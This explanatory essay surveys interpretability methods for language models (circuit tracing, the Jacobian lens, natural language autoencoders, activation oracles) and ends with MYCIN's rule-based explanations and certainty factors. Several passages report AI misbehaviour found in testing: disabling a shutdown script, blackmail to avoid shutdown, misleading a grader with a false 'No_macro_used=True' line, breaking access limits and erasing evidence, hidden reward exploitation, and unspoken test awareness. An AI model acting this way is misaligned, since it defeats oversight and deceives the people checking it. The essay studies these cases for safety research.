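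Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

For a stronger test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this answer, so the model uses a representation of the state. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

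### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku wrote the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it / His hunger was like ...". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it produces one token at a time.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped promote "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that part of the line.

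Lindsey and colleagues tested whether this happened beyond one couplet by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For a poem about clouds and falling rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which no longer rhymes.

This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but weaker evidence that it usually does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan.

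### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass, it computes the approximate sum and the last digit in parallel. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The second path depends on what the researchers call lookup table features, which respond to a particular pair of inputs, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs this extra step. A feature's input before the threshold is a sum of one term for each number, so writing $f(a,b)$ for that input gives

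$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose each of the two numbers contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature is active when the sum of these contributions is positive. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, but a later feature can do it by combining lookup table features.

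When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the approximate path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as it would if both numbers ended in 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for the number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. These results are better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule for the last digit.

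The same lookup table feature, for 6 + 9, is also active in texts with no explicit sum. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This makes it unlikely that the feature is just part of a memorised list of sums.

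### The model's account of how it added

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method. They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. The description is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit. But they found no step that carries a 1, and the description leaves out the approximate path.

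The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped the features it uses to add. The explanation need not match the computation, so a model's correct explanation of a method is weak evidence that it used that method.

The result applies to explanations given after the answer. When a model writes out its steps first, later tokens can depend on them, as they did in the arithmetic experiment at the beginning. Even then, the steps can be misleading, as in another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, where the model already had a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

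### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they acknowledge that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases show that certain computations occur, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

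Freezing attention accounts for some of the failures. A graph can show what a head copied from an earlier token but not why the head attended to that token, so it omits the explanation when the crucial step is determining where to attend. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also kept attention frozen, so they could not reveal effects that depend on changes in attention. Anthropic's later work on attention scores, described above, partly addresses this limitation.

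Tracing can also fail because features are missing. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often involves unusual inputs. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off.

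Each graph also covers only one prompt, and it is hard to combine several into a general account. The researchers looked for a feature active on all of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found none, so even for this simple output, no single feature can be followed across all the graphs. They also tried to read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Many of the largest connections linked unrelated features that may never be active together. Restricting the analysis to arithmetic made most connections understandable, but required knowing in advance which features were relevant.

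The replacement can also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the activations better, did slightly worse on this test. The graphs still predicted reasonably well which features affect each other. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model.

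### Replications and tracing with neurons

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

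Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. Its replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire traced how the model completes the year a war ended, given the year it started. Several influential features were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, as expected. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted high numbers whatever the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790, although 1762 is earlier. Another feature had an effect only for starting years ending in 06 to 14.

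Goodfire confirmed that the method finds relevant, understandable features, but the features did not reproduce the mechanism found in 2023. This may be partly because Goodfire selected them with a single prompt, the one about 1711, and a feature that always favours numbers above 12 works well on that prompt.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper connected with the research lab Transluce, traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of through a transcoder. It reproduced findings from both Anthropic papers and added new ones about how a model represents its user. Because the neurons are part of the model, this method doesn't require training a replacement that might compute the answer differently.

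Ameisen and colleagues also compared their features with neurons and found the neurons substantially worse. But they selected neurons by how active they were, and a very active neuron may have little effect on the answer. The later study chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. Its success suggests that attribution graphs depend less on learned features than Anthropic's team believed. The 2026 dispute over neurons is about the same issue.

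### Why two teams changed their aims

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's original goal as a kind of MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from that goal over the previous year, and in December 2026 Anthropic's team described a similar shift.

The DeepMind team's main reason was that complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding was already useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure but little on the rules of thumb. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier reverse-engineered the modular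 addition network, described this change of view in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to the interview's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if researchers combine it with other techniques.

The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong things. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough or what that accuracy would make possible. It learned more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful requests. It now recommends choosing a task that can show whether the research is working, and trying the simplest methods first.

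The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The result doesn't prove that the model would misbehave outside a test, since subtracting the direction might itself encourage misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers should check.

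Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in some runs to finish a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reasons more to do with urgency. Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Researchers also worry that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems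 without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour may therefore work less well on newer models.

Anthropic's change followed reservations that Lindsey and colleagues expressed in 2025, when they called their method a stepping stone and said that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term way to understand models.

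### The case for a complete account

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full-time on the original goal. It lists Chris Olah, Lucius Bushnaq and Leo Gao among them.

One argument for continuing is that nobody can plan a scientific breakthrough by asking what it will be useful for. A commenter on the DeepMind post gave the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them. The DeepMind team accepts that this could be true and that some researchers should keep exploring freely, but it thinks too many in the field already do, because they enjoy it.

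*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that practical tests will gradually displace attempts to understand models. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, but researchers judge both by the same results, so only methods that score well stay in use, whether or not they explain anything. This is a real risk, but a test can also measure understanding. In one experiment that the DeepMind team cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it.

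The rhyme experiment supports exploration, because Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and might never have trained a probe to look for a plan. But they found the plan with a method that fails on most prompts, so such a discovery doesn't require a complete account of the computation. Completeness matters more for showing that a model contains nothing dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding no problem with their methods would be only modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed one.

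## Can internal states be translated into words?

An attribution graph requires a trained replacement model and a lot of manual labelling, and it explains only one answer. A quicker way to inspect an activation is to translate it into words. Every language model has an output matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token, and the simplest methods apply that matrix to vectors from earlier layers. Newer methods train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences.

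### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position, and let $W_U$ be the output matrix, with one row per token. The logit lens computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output. This treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works fairly well in late layers, where few additions to the stream remain. In early layers it gives mostly noise, because a model can represent a concept along one direction there and along another at the output. Suppose a model with two-entry vectors stores "basketball" along (1, 0) in an early layer, later layers convert this to (0, 1), and the output row for "basketball" is (0, 1). The logit lens multiplies (1, 0) by (0, 1) and gets 0, although the concept is present.

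Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures the conversion between layers. If someone adds a small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position $t$, the final vector at that position or a later one, $t'$, changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta .$$

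This matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, differs from text to text. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 texts, then use the average in place of all the remaining layers:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{text}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

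In the example, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "basketball" gets a high score. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens again.

Averaging separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the logit of "basketball" by 2 in each of four texts. It also raises the logit of "Chicago" by 4 in one text, about Michael Jordan's team, and by 0 in the other three. The averages are 2 and 1, so "basketball" ranks higher. Counting later positions also matters, because the model is unlikely to produce "basketball" immediately after "Jordan" but may do so several words later. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, notes that versions restricted to the next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

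An older method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer, because training rewards anything that correlates with the output. The Jacobian lens avoids this by measuring the effect of a tiny change. It also takes little compute. Nanda's group reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B after averaging over only 25 texts.

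### The J-space

The Jacobian lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these directions could produce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to vectors that combine a small number of the directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such vector. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

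To find out whether the model uses this small part, the researchers swapped concepts. They measured how much of two lens directions an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest alone. If $V$ has the two directions as its columns, $c$ holds the two amounts and σ exchanges them, the new activation is

$$h + V\,(\sigma(c)-c).$$

Swapping "spider" and "ant" in an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would leave it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept for another produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

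The swap might work because the "spider" direction already contains some "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. But swapping intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate. Nanda considered a similar alternative for a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The question might activate a general "Frenchness", which combines with "capital" to give Paris. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well. In the Claude results, the country swap worked better in the middle layers, though Nanda's group found some prompts on Qwen where the two were comparable.

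The researchers also located the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each resulting vector into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. When they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the concept back into the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6%.

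The lens shows the steps of an arithmetic calculation in order. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5. It ranked 42 first about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the last layers. In activation patching experiments, the model depended on these values at the same depths.

### What survives without the J-space

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. When the researchers removed directions over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and it translated, summarised and completed analogies worse than the smaller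 Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

Some computations don't use the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. Given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, the model named García Márquez. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the replacement.

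The lens can also miss a computation entirely, so a readout with no sign of one is poor evidence that the model isn't doing it. Claude keeps a running count of characters to decide where to break lines, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but didn't move the line break.

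### An approximate view of working memory

The lens can only show concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions to a model through a document it reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and compares it with the activation. The model's vocabulary also affects which concepts the lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear at ambiguous sentences. Subtracting their directions made the model worse at working out the context, although the group calls these results preliminary.

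A ranked list can also include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether the unreadable first third of the network lacks such concepts or whether the averaged Jacobian is a bad approximation there.

Nanda concluded that the experiments provide strong evidence for a working memory, where the model stores intermediate results that many later components can read. Nanda regards the lens as an approximate way to read this memory, likely to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. The swaps fail on 30% of questions, which fits this view, though in some of those cases the model may have reached the answer without the intermediate step. Nanda would use the lens more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them.

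One safety experiment shows why confirmation is harder. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these words and related directions, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. They concluded that the model had behaved well partly because it was aware of the test. But Nanda points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may continue differently for that reason alone.

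### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

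$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through the discrete words it outputs. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

$L$ does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. They measured success as the share of variance explained, like the $R^2$ of a probe. This share was 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries, and the full training raised it to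 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models.

They then tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores improved with training, but sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score rose from 83% to 86%. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it didn't depend much on exact wording.

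Editing a description can also change what the model does. In the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, the description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in that description and changed related words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

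### What auditors found

Early pre-release versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. The descriptions only had to suggest this hypothesis, which the researchers then tested by searching the training data, where they found such examples.

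A more controlled test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the reason for the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could find the reason without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. Its success also depended on the layer it was trained on, as text from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the scoring flaws behind them.

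Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. These rates tended to fall when the prompts were made more realistic. On ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

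### True themes and invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Readers can check claims about the text but not claims about what the model was planning, and nobody knows whether the claims about planning are equally unreliable.

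Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the training objective. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. They also object to the wording of Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which refers to turning Claude's "thoughts" into text and could lead readers to treat a description as testimony.

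Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter to reconstruction by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative in descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and changing a claim noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, since the test also missed most cases in which Dingeto knew the activation contained the topic. Still, a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a particular name or number is right.

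Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the autoencoder developed private codes made of false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could recover little from these statements. The French translation test could miss such codes because a faithful translation preserves a false statement.

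### Tests with known answers

The most encouraging outside evidence concerns information that the model can't or won't output. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without outputting it. The NLAs were made for the original models and weren't retrained, but they output the word at 14–27% of positions.

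In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs), Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is a language model and may do some of the inference, so this doesn't prove that all the information was in the activations.

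A short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, reduced invented details and made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. With longer training, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem even as reconstruction improved, perhaps because mentioning the method did little to help reconstruct the activation.

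Explaining why a model behaved as it did is harder. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They used the NLA description to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds helped on this test.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on naturally occurring mistakes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict from the original transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Giving it an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a question-answering model for activations didn't improve its predictions. Knowing which concepts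 are active is not enough to predict what would happen without one of them. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" These models, called activation oracles, learn from examples where the answer is known from the original text. They let a researcher ask about a specific property that an NLA's description may leave out. But the question itself suggests an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible yes without finding evidence for it in the activation.

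Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question could change scores by about 10%, and one oracle confidently explained a model's answer about electronic locks with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. They acknowledge that their training data was narrow. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports similar problems with an existing oracle. When predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, the oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic problems, it produced made-up numbers.

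### Reasoning that models don't write down

Methods for translating internal states into words matter more as models' written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. This is already a concern with Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

NLAs have suggested reasoning that models did not write down. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The model gave no reason in its written output, but the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of the same model broke through a system's access limits and removed the evidence. The descriptions referred to the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

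Following a whole chain of unwritten steps is much harder. In one test, open models had to answer easy competition maths problems immediately, and researchers read an NLA description of the activation just before each answer. Gemma 3 27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. For those 45, 84% of the descriptions mentioned the answer, but only 16% contained anything like a coherent solution. Among the descriptions for its 78 wrong answers, only one contained anything like a coherent solution. Some of the apparent reasoning may also be invented. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the activation could be reconstructed as well from the best of ten attempts as from the real description.

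The Jacobian lens showed intermediate values of Opus 4.5's arithmetic in order, so some steps that a model doesn't write out are readable. But its creators warn that a model might become so practised at a harmful behaviour that it no longer needs the J-space to carry it out, just as it doesn't need the J-space to choose where to break a line.

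## How legible were the rules of expert systems?

People could read an expert system's knowledge directly, without a lens or a second network, because other people had written it as if-then rules. MYCIN, begun at Stanford University in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of the project's collected papers, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), lists understandability among the program's design goals, along with expert-level answers and room for new knowledge. The team considered storing the medical knowledge as a network of linked facts but chose rules, partly because the doctors on the project could follow and criticise the lines of reasoning that rules produced.

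### Rules and the engine that applies them

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them. Each rule, also called a production rule, has conditions and a conclusion.

Suppose the knowledge base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from a known fact, A, and concludes B and then C. In backward chaining, it starts from the question of whether C is true. It finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then finds the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and asks the user about A. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, so it asked the user only for facts that some rule required.

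The program grew to about 500 rules. Rule 37 concerns an unidentified organism grown from a patient's sample. In slightly simpler words, it has four conditions:

1. The organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory stain).
2. It is rod-shaped.
3. It can grow with or without oxygen.
4. The patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

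### Asking WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation that uses this rule. MYCIN is trying to identify an organism. Rule 3 could identify it but requires the organism's family, which rule 37 can supply. The first three conditions of rule 37 already hold, so the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

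Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program prints rule 37, separating the three conditions it has established from the one it has not. The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up a level and prints rule 3, which uses the organism's family to identify it. The doctor then types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program knows that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and the program cites rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

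The program produces these answers from a record it keeps during the consultation. For each goal, the record lists the rules tried, whether they succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. WHY follows the record up towards the main goal, and HOW follows it down towards the evidence. The record also lets the program explain conclusions it didn't reach. In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a doctor asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The answer is that rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but it requires a round organism, and this one was not round.

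The English comes from the rule itself. In LISP, the language of the program, the condition about the stain is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. The engine runs this expression as code, and a template turns the same expression into "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The rules used only about 60 such building blocks, so a new rule usually needed no new template. Such an explanation is faithful about which rules led to a conclusion, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. It is less reliable about how the engine works, because the explanation routines never read the engine's code. Programmers had built their own knowledge of the engine into those routines, so the explanations could have been wrong if someone had changed the engine without updating them.

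### What the certainty factors meant

The 0.8 in rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. When the conditions are uncertain, the program takes the lowest of their certainty factors and multiplies it by the rule's. In the consultation above, rule 27 gave growth with or without oxygen a certainty factor of 0.8. If the other three conditions are certain, rule 37 supports Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

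When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $X$ and $Y$, the program combines them as

$$X + Y(1-X).$$

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined factor of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1, which represents certainty.

Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that this formula assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Let λ be the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. When λ is at least 1, the certainty factor can be read as (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to λ = 2.5 and a factor of 0.5 to λ = 2. In probability theory, independent evidence is combined by multiplying these ratios. The product is 5, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.8, the same value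 the formula gives.

Medical evidence is often not independent, and the formula then counts the same information more than once. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster each have a factor of 0.5. The formula combines them to give 0.875, even when all three come from one source and the combined factor should be only 0.5.

Chaining causes another problem. Suppose that under one rule a burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, and under another an earthquake is evidence that the alarm has sounded. News of an earthquake then raises belief in the alarm, and therefore in a burglary. It should lower belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Each rule is sensible by itself, and the error appears only when the engine joins them. Writing a separate rule for every combination of observations would fix this,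 but ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 combinations. Edward Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (Heckerman and Shortliffe), which recommends a method based on probability theory instead.

Individual numbers were also hard to interpret. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, acknowledges that most of them mixed probability with costs and benefits. A rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A low number could also mean that the rule's author doubted it. A reader who saw 0.4 couldn't tell whether a disease was fairly likely, dangerous to miss, or poorly understood.

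Small factors made the rules less independent than they looked. The program treated a condition as unknown unless its factor exceeded 0.2. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combined to 0.19, too low to affect later rules, but a third raised the total to 0.27. In 1976, members of the project argued by email about meningitis rules that relied on many small factors adding up. William Clancey, then a student, objected that adjusting such numbers to improve the program's behaviour meant a rule was no longer a self-contained piece of knowledge.

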